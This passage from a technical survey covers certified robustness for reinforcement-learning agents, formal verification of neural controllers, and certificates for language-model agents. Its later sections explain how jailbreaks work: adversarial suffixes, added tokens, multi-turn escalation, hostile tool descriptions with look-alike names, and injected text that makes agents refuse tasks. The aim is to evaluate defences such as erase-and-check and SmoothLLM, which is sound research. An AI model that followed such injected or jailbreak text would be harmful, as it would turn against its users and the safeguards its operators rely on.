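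Training with CAMP barely widened the smallest gap between the two best actions. Over 10,000 games of Cartpole, that gap was at most 0.0002 for agents trained with CAMP and 0 for agents trained in other ways. This is far too small to certify an action, so the higher floors probably come from the many steps on which the gap is wider.

The Atari budgets are also small. With brightness running from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.05 and 0.1, and the gains in Pong were most visible for budgets between about 0.04 and 0.25. Changing every pixel of a single frame by one brightness level (1/255) uses a budget of 0.33. At σ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, even an agent that won all 10,000 trial rounds could not have a certified success rate above one half for budgets beyond 0.34, barely more than that one-frame change uses.

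An attacker who alters all 100 frames of a round by one level uses a budget of 3.3, which reduces the floor to almost zero. Yet Zhang and colleagues used bound propagation to certify every step of their Pong agent against this same change. The weaker attack of Huang and colleagues, which changes each pixel by 0.001, would use about 0.84 over 100 frames, still far too large to certify with policy smoothing. Policy smoothing is better suited to an attacker who makes large but rare changes, for example to a few pixels in a few frames.

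### Other ways to compute the floor

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) find the floor by solving an optimisation problem. An attack changes how likely each possible episode is, and they measure this change with an f-divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For a given budget, they work out how large the divergence can become, then look for the lowest expected reward among all distributions over episodes within that limit. There are infinitely many such distributions, but a standard transformation reduces the search to a convex problem with two unknowns. They use 1,000 trial episodes to choose values for the two unknowns and 10,000 new ones to compute a floor with 99% confidence.

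For ℓ2 budgets, they report higher floors than policy smoothing in Cartpole and Freeway, especially at larger budgets in Freeway. The advantage shrinks as σ grows. On Cartpole, the calculation for each budget took 0.016 seconds instead of 0.039.

The divergence cannot explain the higher floors. Both methods use only the rewards from undisturbed noisy episodes. The one-step game shows that, with unlimited episodes, no valid method can get a higher floor from these rewards than policy smoothing does, so a genuine improvement would have to come from accounting better for the limited number of episodes.

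Mu and colleagues also offer certificates for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. These certificates again use the total variation distance, which also limits how much an attack can change the probability of any event. Their printed formula for the limit on this distance, 2Φ(ε/2σ² − 1), must contain a mistake, because it gives 0.32 when there is no disturbance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) derives 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which correctly gives 0.

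Even with the right formula, the ℓ1 certificate adds little. The ℓ2 length of a disturbance is never greater than its ℓ1 length, so policy smoothing with budget ε already covers every ℓ1 attack of size ε. If the success rate is 0.99 and ε = σ, policy smoothing guarantees 0.91, while subtracting the total variation distance guarantees only 0.61.

A more useful extension provides certificates for changed actions, where the adversary leaves the observations alone but may replace a limited number of the agent's actions. The agent deliberately takes a bad action with a fixed probability at each step, both in training and in testing. This randomness in its actions serves the same purpose as Gaussian noise in its observations. In Cartpole, agents that deliberately took bad actions more often were more robust to the attack.

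### Floors for risk-averse operators

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose that one agent always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both average 0.9, but an operator who fears a total failure will prefer the first. Li and colleagues express this preference with the exponential utility of the total reward R,

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β below 0.

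For small β, this utility is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β means a stronger dislike of risk. The first agent has a utility of 0.9 for every β. The second has 0.84 at β = −1 and 0.45 at β = −5.

Li and colleagues extend the method of ReCePS to certify a lower bound on this utility. Policy smoothing can also certify one, because the utility depends only on the distribution of the total reward, and the theorem bounds that distribution at every level. In the example, under an attack with a budget of B = σ, the second agent's chance of success is at least 0.61, so its utility is at least 0.49 at β = −1.

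Their derivation assumes that the adversary disturbs only the first state, which by itself would exclude nearly every attack that matters. But the theorem of Kumar and colleagues limits how much an adaptive adversary can change the probability of any event, no matter when in the episode it uses its budget. This justifies the same limits on the divergence for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets in the experiments, so the assumption does not invalidate those results.

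The experiments vary the caution used in training and in evaluation separately. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the floors rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. This happened even when the evaluation used the ordinary average. Cartpole showed a similar pattern.

For example, in a machine maintenance task, the agent sees how worn a machine is and decides whether to repair it for a cost of 2 or wait and risk a forced repair that costs 5. The best policy is to repair once the wear passes some threshold. A cautious agent has a lower threshold, so a false reading is less likely to stop it from repairing a badly worn machine. An agent that is too cautious repairs healthy machines, and the extra cost outweighs the gain.

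Li and colleagues report that cautious training helps most at large budgets, but some of their budgets are too large for a meaningful floor. In Lunar Lander, the noise level σ is 0.05 and the budgets run up to 1, or 20σ. At a budget of 20σ, even a success rate of 0.9997 gives a guaranteed rate of practically zero, and no other valid method can do better from the same trial rewards. The floor can then reflect little more than the lowest reward an episode can produce.

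### The simulator and the real system

All these floors start from trial episodes, which researchers have so far run in simulation. The confidence level covers bad luck in the trials, but it doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the place where the agent will work. The theorem also magnifies such differences. Suppose that an agent succeeds 99% of the time in simulation but only 95% of the time on the real machine, before any attack:

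| Budget | Floor calculated from the simulator | Floor for the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| σ | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 2σ | 0.63 | 0.36 |

The difference grows from 4 points without an attack to 27 points at a budget of 2σ. The budget B covers only errors in what the agent observes, so wind, a worn motor or an unusual starting position could each cause such a difference.

Trials on the real system would avoid the mismatch, as long as conditions stay the same afterwards. An operator needs 299 episodes without a failure, or 473 with one, to establish a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. That may be practical for a robot arm that sorts parcels, but a single failed trial of an aircraft or a car may be the accident that the certificate was meant to prevent.

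## Can safety be proved for a controller and its environment together?

Engineers who know the equations of a machine's motion can prove safety without trial runs. They calculate every state that the controller and its environment could enter together, and check that none is unsafe. Such a proof has no sampling error, and it applies to the agent as it is, with no noise added. It also covers an adaptive adversary, because the calculation allows for every sequence of disturbances within the stated limits.

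### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis begins with a set of starting states and repeats three operations at each time step:

1. Bound the controller's output over the current set, for example with linear bounds like those of CROWN.
2. Push the states, the outputs and every allowed disturbance through the dynamics, to get a set that contains every possible next state.
3. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, and use it as the starting set for the next step.

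The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones. If the computed sets contain no unsafe states, the system is safe. If they do contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach those states.

Take a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step the controller moves it back by half its offset x, and the wind pushes it by up to 0.1 metres either way:

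x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t), with u(t) = −0.5x(t) and |d(t)| ≤ 0.1.

A crude analysis treats x and u as separate intervals. At the start, x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next offset lies between −1.6 and 1.6. That range includes an impossible case, in which the car is a metre to the right and the controller steers it further right. The next step then starts from the inflated range:

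| Step | True largest offset (m) | Bound from separate intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.88 |

If the lane ends 2 metres from the centre, the proof fails at the second step, although the car never strays beyond 1 metre.

The remedy is to write each offset in terms of the starting offset and the gusts, which makes the bounds exact. The first two offsets become x(1) = 0.5x(0) + d(0) and x(2) = 0.25x(0) + 0.5d(0) + d(1). For a neural controller, whose output is nonlinear, a verifier can enclose the output between two lines. If these are −0.5x − 0.05 and −0.5x + 0.05, the gap acts like an extra gust of up to 0.05 metres, and the long-run limit on the offset rises from 0.2 to 0.3 metres.

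With two or more state variables, the shape of the set causes a similar problem. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, much as a spring turns position into velocity and back. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set has turned full circle and matches the original square, but an analysis that draws a new box at every step ends with a box 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and combining all eight rotations before drawing a box avoids it.

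*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) describes the trade-off between the two approaches. "Concrete" analysis computes a new set at every step, which is fast but increasingly pessimistic. "Symbolic" analysis keeps the links between steps and gives much tighter sets, but it slows down as the number of steps grows because the verifier has to analyse a chain with one copy of the controller per step. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) identifies scalability as the main difficulty with symbolic analysis.

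### How far the tools get

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduced CLIPPER, a tool that brings the dynamics into the neural-network verifier. For example, a vehicle's motion may depend on its speed times the cosine of its heading. CLIPPER encloses such a function between two planes with adjustable slopes, much as α-CROWN encloses a ReLU between two lines, so a single pass can bound the controller and the dynamics together.

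If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can split a neuron, or split the range of a state variable at any time step. Splitting in the middle of an episode has no counterpart in single-network verification. With a limit of 96 pieces, it gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting states.

The test problems came from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying controlled systems, whose 2025 edition Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Each problem requires the system to reach a goal, avoid unsafe states, or both. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, against eight for CORA, the best of the other tools. However, four of the 12 requirements are false in the version tested, and there "solved" means only that the tool computed the reachable sets. The other eight are the ones a tool could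 certify:

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |
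| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |

CLIPPER certified six true requirements and CORA certified five. None of the six tools compared could certify the quadrotor or the docking task. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CORA is faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks because the sets in those tasks rotate. CLIPPER stores each set as an upright box, which is prone to wrapping, while CORA uses zonotopes, whose sides can slant.

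CLIPPER never split a neuron on these problems. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass. Most of the error came from the equations of motion, so a better network verifier alone would not have helped much.

### Continuous time

The CLIPPER tests used discrete time, replacing smooth motion with jumps by assuming that rates of change stay constant during each time step. A real quadrotor keeps moving between steps, so a proof for the jumps does not cover it.

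The competition itself uses continuous time. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report that two of this year's four tools verified the quadrotor. CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's bounds with polynomial approximations of the motion, divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes.

No tool verified the docking task in continuous time either. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The margin is also very small. At the closest starting point, the highest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate of the set of reachable states includes speeds above the limit. JuliaReach, another competitor, proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities in each direction.

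The pole-balancing task shows the effect of frequent decisions. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. Only CORA proved anything, and only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

The competition's controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The list of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025.

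### Following an aircraft through its advisories

One competition task follows an aircraft from one advisory to the next, which the ACAS Xu properties could not do. It tests VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend and consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

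The pilot may respond to an advisory with more or less acceleration. The tools either assumed a middling response or chose the one that brings the aircraft closest together:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middling response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Some of the violations would have occurred whatever advisory the networks gave. At 25.5 feet per second and above, even the hardest pull-up in the model, a third of the acceleration due to gravity, leaves the aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically after two seconds from some starting positions. The requirement also ignores horizontal distance, although the aircraft are still 25 seconds apart at the start. The verification results are correct, but a violation of this requirement does not mean the aircraft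 are close to colliding.

### Proofs for unlimited time

All these proofs cover only a fixed time horizon. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for a function of the state that can change in only one direction, then check that this holds for a single step from every state in a region. The earlier proof that the simple controller keeps the cart within a third of a metre of the middle worked this way.

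A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state x\*. If g(x) is the state that follows x when the controller acts, V must satisfy

V(x\*) = 0, and for every other x in the region, V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x).

V is like a height that falls at every step until the system reaches the bottom. For the car without wind, V(x) = x² works because halving the offset divides V by four.

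A verifier treats V, the controller and the dynamics as one large function and uses branch and bound to prove that V(x) − V(g(x)) is positive over a box of states. At the target itself the difference is zero, so no strict inequality can hold there. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. Their example code checks that

V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001.

As long as the state never leaves the box, this proves that V falls to about 0.00001 and stays there, which is enough for most machines. A state near the edge of the box may step outside even while V falls, so the proof covers only the states with V ≤ c, where c is small enough that they all fit inside the box.

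A barrier function B proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. B must be negative at every unsafe state, and the system has to start where B is at least zero. For a machine whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command and g(x) now describes the command's effect, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state the condition as

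∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

The first two terms add up to the rate at which B changes under the best available command. Well inside the safe region B may fall, but at the boundary, where B = 0, some command must stop it from falling further. (The general condition allows any increasing function of B that is zero at zero. Here it is B times a positive constant α.)

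In a continuous version of the lane example, let the offset x change at the rate −0.5x + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1, and take B(x) = 1 − x² and α = 1. The rate of change of B is x² − 2xd, which is at least x² − 0.2|x|. Adding B gives at least 1 − 0.2|x|, which is never below 0.8 while the car is within a metre of the centre. So a car that starts within a metre of the centre stays within a metre of it indefinitely.

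This example uses the controller's actual command. The general condition uses the best available command, so meeting it proves only that a safe command exists in every state, and the controller can still issue an unsafe one and crash.

Finding a barrier function by hand is hard for complicated systems, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as one and then verify it. Vertovec and colleagues extend linear bounds to the network's gradient, which is multiplied by the system's dynamics in the barrier condition. They divide the states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and if the bounds can't settle whether the condition holds on a piece, they split it along its longest edge. On one problem, verifying a barrier network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, a solver that works with the exact formulas. Their method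 also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out.

How long a check takes depends on more than the network's size. Checking another barrier network with two layers of 64 neurons, for a different system, took 36 minutes and involved more than three million pieces. A failed check also doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because the proposed barrier function may be wrong even if the system is safe.

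### False observations inside the loop

The methods above usually assume that the controller knows the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lets an adversary choose the error in the controller's state estimate at every moment, within fixed bounds.

The method works backwards from the end of the episode. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the nearest failure, so that l(x) is zero or less once the system has failed. At the end, the value of each state is l(x). At each earlier step, it is the smaller of l(x) and the lowest next-step value that any allowed error can lead to. States whose value is still positive at the start are safe against every allowed sequence of errors. The calculation resembles the worst-case Bellman equation, but it keeps the smallest l(x) along the path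 instead of adding up rewards. In continuous time it becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states.

In one test, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and set the bounds to cover a chosen share of those errors. They could prove safety with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors.

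The remaining 0.32% matters over many images. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 errors in 20 seconds stayed within the bounds would be only 53%. The proof no longer applies once an error exceeds the bounds, though a single such error need not push the aircraft off the runway. The errors on a real runway may also differ from those in the simulator.

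In a second test, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a lunar rover with random errors from each state on the grid. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. For a simplified rover with a neural controller, they also compared their method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets and draws a new box at every step. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds, mainly because of wrapping.

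The grid avoids wrapping but limits the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a grid over the rover's three state variables and time has 100 million points. A grid over the quadrotor's 12 variables would have 10²⁴ points, even without time. The grid solution is also a numerical approximation, so it lacks the strict soundness of bound propagation.

### Controllers that see images

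The taxiing proof replaces the camera and its network with a bound on their combined error. Analysing the network itself requires a description of which images each physical state can produce, and nobody has an equation for that. In a test of an emergency braking system, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) therefore replaced the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the distance to a stopped obstacle and four random numbers. A verifier can then treat the image generator, the controller and the car's motion as one system with only two state variables, distance and speed.

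They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For the version that brakes 20 times a second, 3,868 cells remained undecided, meaning that simulation had found no crash but the verifier could not prove safety. Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER and a simple physical argument to these cells. For the physical argument, they assumed that the brakes do nothing and checked whether drag alone keeps the car from reaching the obstacle in time, which requires no analysis of the image network. Together, the two methods settled 1,116 cells and left 2,752 undecided, more than a quarter of the grid.

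Even a complete proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce. In this test each of the four random numbers stays within 0.01 of zero, so images at a given distance vary only slightly. Glare, rain or a sticker on the obstacle would fall outside the proof unless the generator reproduced them. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) says that such methods need realistic models of cameras and other sensors before they can be used on real safety-critical systems.

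### The proof concerns a model

The same objection applies to every result in this section. In a pendulum task from the competition, the result depended on how time was modelled. The pendulum starts up to 1.175 radians from upright and must be within 1 radian of upright from half a second onwards. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds while the pendulum moves smoothly. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found a run that fails. Akinwande and colleagues also found a failing run when they modelled the pendulum as moving in jumps. All of them used the same physical pendulum and the same network.

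The benchmark models also leave out most of what could go wrong. In nearly all the CLIPPER tasks, nothing disturbs the system after the start, so the proofs cover a range of starting states but no gusts or sensor errors. In the cruise-control task, the car in front always brakes the same way. An engineer can add disturbances, but this enlarges the sets and makes proofs harder to find.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the cruise-control task, these parts are the equations for the two cars, the minimum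 distance between them, and CLIPPER. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme built around a similar plan, with Dalrymple as its director.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first part outside such narrow settings. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof by itself establishes only facts about symbols. A guarantee about the world also needs an accurate model and detailed data about present conditions, and he argues that neither is available for the most serious threats, which involve biology and human behaviour.

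One reply is that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can leave unknown quantities open, as the lane example does with the wind, and the proof holds if the true values lie within the allowed range. But a wider range supports weaker conclusions. With gusts of up to d metres per step, the car's long-run offset can reach 2d, so if d exceeds 1, nobody can prove that the car stays in a lane that ends 2 metres from the centre. Likewise, if the model allows people to respond to an email in any way, nobody can use it to prove that the email does no harm.

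Supporters also propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup controller when events depart from the model. This suits a car, which can often brake to a stop if the monitor reacts early enough. It helps much less with irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

The critics' case is therefore strongest for agents that deal with people and the open internet. For a machine with known physics, engineers can check the model against measurements and include the size of its errors in the proof as a disturbance. Some useful properties of a software agent can be proved without modelling people. Proving that an assistant never pays more than £100 without approval requires a model of the payment system and the assistant's access to it, but not of how the recipient will react.

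## Can the choices of a language-model agent be certified?

A rule that caps payments at £100 does not stop an assistant from paying £90 to the wrong person. Ruling that out would require certifying the model's own choices, which depend on text. Smoothing and bound propagation both rely on small changes to numbers, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but a word like "pay" cannot be changed slightly in this way. Verifiers built for language models, such as ZonoGPT, also work on numbers.

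Limiting the number of edits doesn't solve the problem, because a small edit can change the meaning. Adding "do not" to "pay the invoice" takes two words, and changing £100 to £900 takes one character. An assistant whose action stayed the same under every such edit would be ignoring its instructions.

The model's output also makes certification difficult. "I'll pay it now" and "Paying the invoice" lead to the same payment, but a classifier certificate would treat them as different labels. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token answers, so the answers to noisy copies of an input would rarely match word for word.

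### From free text to a few actions

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an oracle, a program or second language model that sorts each answer into one of a few classes. For a service robot, the classes are commands such as "move forward" or "open the gripper", and the oracle may only need to correct typing errors. For a chatbot, the classes may be "harmful" and "harmless". For open questions, the oracle groups answers that mean the same thing. The certifier adds Gaussian noise to the model's input picture, keeps the written instruction fixed, and counts the oracle's labels as votes. The usual formula then gives a certified radius for the picture.

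The oracle can make mistakes. If the robot simply carries out the command that the oracle names, these don't affect the certificate, because the model and the oracle together form the base classifier. Mistakes matter when the guarantee concerns the true class, for example whether the answers really are harmless. Let q be the lower bound on the share of answers that the oracle labels harmless, and e the oracle's error rate. Seferis and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true share:

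p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.944, which is higher than q because random mistakes make a large majority look smaller. They conclude that q is a safe lower bound whenever e is below one half, so nobody needs to know e exactly.

This conclusion depends on the proof's assumption that the oracle is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers. Suppose instead that it never mislabels a harmless answer but labels 40% of harmful ones harmless. If only a third of the answers are harmless, the oracle still labels 60% of all answers harmless, and the method wrongly certifies that most answers are harmless. Anyone relying on such a certificate should measure the two error rates separately.

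In the tests, LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads pictures and text, received harmful requests with a picture, and a second model judged whether LLaVA refused. With σ = 0.5, 100 noisy copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half the radius from 10,000. These ratios are close to those for unanimous votes. On four GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

Using fewer copies saves time but reduces the largest radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.5, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.75, which is too small to cover a change of one brightness level to every value of an ImageNet-sized picture. A certificate from 10,000 copies could cover that change.

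Seferis and colleagues describe the robot case but mainly test refusals. Each certificate covers one picture and one instruction, so a robot that takes hundreds of steps would face the same difficulties as the Atari agents. Policy smoothing may suit such a robot better because it applies to any policy, including a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. But its guarantee would still not cover changes to the instructions.

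### Erasing what the attacker added

Erase-and-check gives a real proof for text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed it against jailbreaks, in which a user adds tokens to a harmful request so that the model complies. (Two of them, Aounon Kumar and Soheil Feizi, also worked on policy smoothing.)

The method needs a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end of a request. The system runs the filter on the prompt as it arrives, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the attacker added 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens erased is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the system also blocks the attacked prompt, whichever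 12 tokens the attacker chose.

The same argument works for tokens added elsewhere, but the system has to check more versions. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, the numbers are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1.3 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

With a small text classifier as the filter, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for up to six, on short test prompts.

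The guarantee holds as long as the filter flags the original request, and ordinary tests can check this without simulating an attack. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. The small classifier, trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set, so with 95% confidence its true rate on requests of the same kind is at least 97.5%. If an attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it, the reworded version counts as a new original request, which the filter may miss.

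Each extra version the filter checks also adds a chance of flagging a safe prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version still passed 97% of safe prompts. Its accuracy fell faster when the added block could be anywhere, while the trained classifier passed more than 98% even with blocks of up to 30 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues do not certify the reverse case, in which an attack makes a safe prompt look harmful, because users have no reason to get their own requests refused. This reasoning doesn't carry over to agents, because a stranger who writes a web page the agent reads may want the agent to stop working.

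### Attacks that break when the text changes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends against jailbreaks by randomly changing the prompt and taking a majority vote over the responses. Automated attacks often produce a suffix of odd-looking characters, and these suffixes are fragile. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's responses. A checker classifies each response as harmful or harmless, and the system returns one from the larger group.

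The certificate assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. The chance that one copy is safe is then the chance that at least k of the random changes fall in the suffix. For example, if a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and each copy gets 24 random changes, then with k = 8 each copy is safe with a probability of about 0.86. A vote among ten copies gives a safe response about 99.9% of the time.

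Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one. Taken literally, it is false for any request that has two working suffixes of the same length that differ in at least k characters, because changing one into the other produces a suffix that still works. The assumption also concerns the attack, which the defender doesn't control. An attacker can look for wording that still works after characters are changed, and the formula gives no guarantee against such wording.

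Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, weaken the assumption. They allow a share ε of the randomly changed versions to keep working even after k or more changes to the suffix, which multiplies the chance that a copy is safe by at least 1 − ε. They also measured how attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters weaken as more characters change. The success rate fell roughly exponentially and did not drop suddenly to zero. One fitted curve for Llama 2 is

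success rate = 0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. From this curve they choose k = 6 and ε = 0.05 for an operator who wants the defence to succeed 95% of the time, and suggest ten copies.

With the same prompt lengths as above, their formula gives each copy a 93% chance of being safe, and a vote among ten copies would succeed more than 99.99% of the time. But the formula requires ε for one particular attack, while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose that 95 suffixes out of 100 never survive six changes and the other five always do. The average survival rate is 5%, but voting doesn't help against those five, so the defence succeeds about 95% of the time however many copies it uses.

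Both versions of the SmoothLLM certificate are therefore calculated from an empirical assumption about known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. They note that PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes the jailbreak in ordinary language, requires a higher k than the odd-looking suffixes do.

Other certificates cover attacks that replace words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) hides random words in a sentence, fills the gaps with similar words, and takes a vote on the label across the resulting samples. Suppose it keeps 4 of 20 words each time. If an attacker changes two words, 37% of the samples keep at least one of them, so with two possible labels, the leading one needs more than 87% of the votes to be certified. If the attacker changes three words, the share of affected samples rises to 51%, and even a unanimous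 vote would not certify the label.

CluCERT multiplies the affected share by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how well the replacements preserve the meaning. A smaller γ gives a larger certified radius, but the certificate is sound only if the chosen γ holds for every change the attacker may make. The usual proof also requires that the replacement for a hidden word depend only on the visible words. Synonym replacement doesn't meet this requirement, because a synonym depends on the hidden word, which the attacker may have changed.

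### Hostile tool descriptions

When an agent needs a tool, a search program picks a shortlist from a large catalogue, and the model selects one by reading the names and descriptions. In many catalogues, anyone can publish a tool. *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) measures how often the agent still picks a suitable tool after an attacker has added hostile ones.

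ToolCert uses a catalogue of 300 tools and a shortlist of ten. A language model acts as the attacker, writing tools that copy the parameters of the one the agent last chose, imitate its name with look-alike letters, or carry labels such as "official" and "v2". It sees the agent's choice and tries again, for up to ten rounds. A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. ToolCert runs many trials and calculates a lower bound on the success rate with 95% confidence.

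The main results cover Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Phi-4, in sizes from 4 to 14 billion parameters. The lower bound fell close to zero when the attacker added deceptively attractive tools or filled the shortlist with near-copies, which pushed the correct tool off the shortlist in 91% of cases. In a separate test, guaranteeing the correct tool a place on the shortlist raised accuracy under attack from 0.28 to only 0.44, so the model's own choice was also a weak point. The strict scoring, which counts one mistake in ten rounds as a failure, may explain part of the fall. But for attacks on the shortlist and the model's choice, the bound was already below 20% after one round.

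The bound is an average over the attacks that Yeon and colleagues' attacker model generates, although they describe it as a worst-case guarantee. A more skilful attacker could succeed more often, so even a high score would not have certified that the agent is safe. Unlike policy smoothing, ToolCert has no theorem that extends the result from the sampled trials to every attack within a budget.

A low score is more informative, because a real attacker can do at least as well by copying the method. For such a score, the upper end of the confidence interval is the useful figure, since a lower bound near zero could also result from too few trials.

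One of the attacks inserts text into a tool's description that makes the agent refuse the task. Erase-and-check does not cover this reverse case. The attack lowered the agents' performance, though less than the most effective attacks did.

### Guarantees over several turns

An attacker can also spread a jailbreak over a conversation, beginning with innocent questions. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start from a bound for this case. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, from every safe state and for every adversary message, then it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. The bound holds even against an adaptive adversary, but it shrinks quickly, and at p = 0.95 it is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

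To improve on this, they group the states of a conversation into clusters and bound the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving between clusters. This can help if moves between clusters are the risky part and something limits how often the adversary can make them.

They also assume a property called persistence, meaning that with probability at least β, the next state is safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of the current state's distance from the unsafe region. From this they derive the bound βᵏ, which they present as an improvement on pᵏ when β is greater than p. But β cannot be greater than p, because the next state cannot be more likely to be safe and meet a further condition than to be safe. The bound βᵏ is valid, but it is never better than pᵏ.

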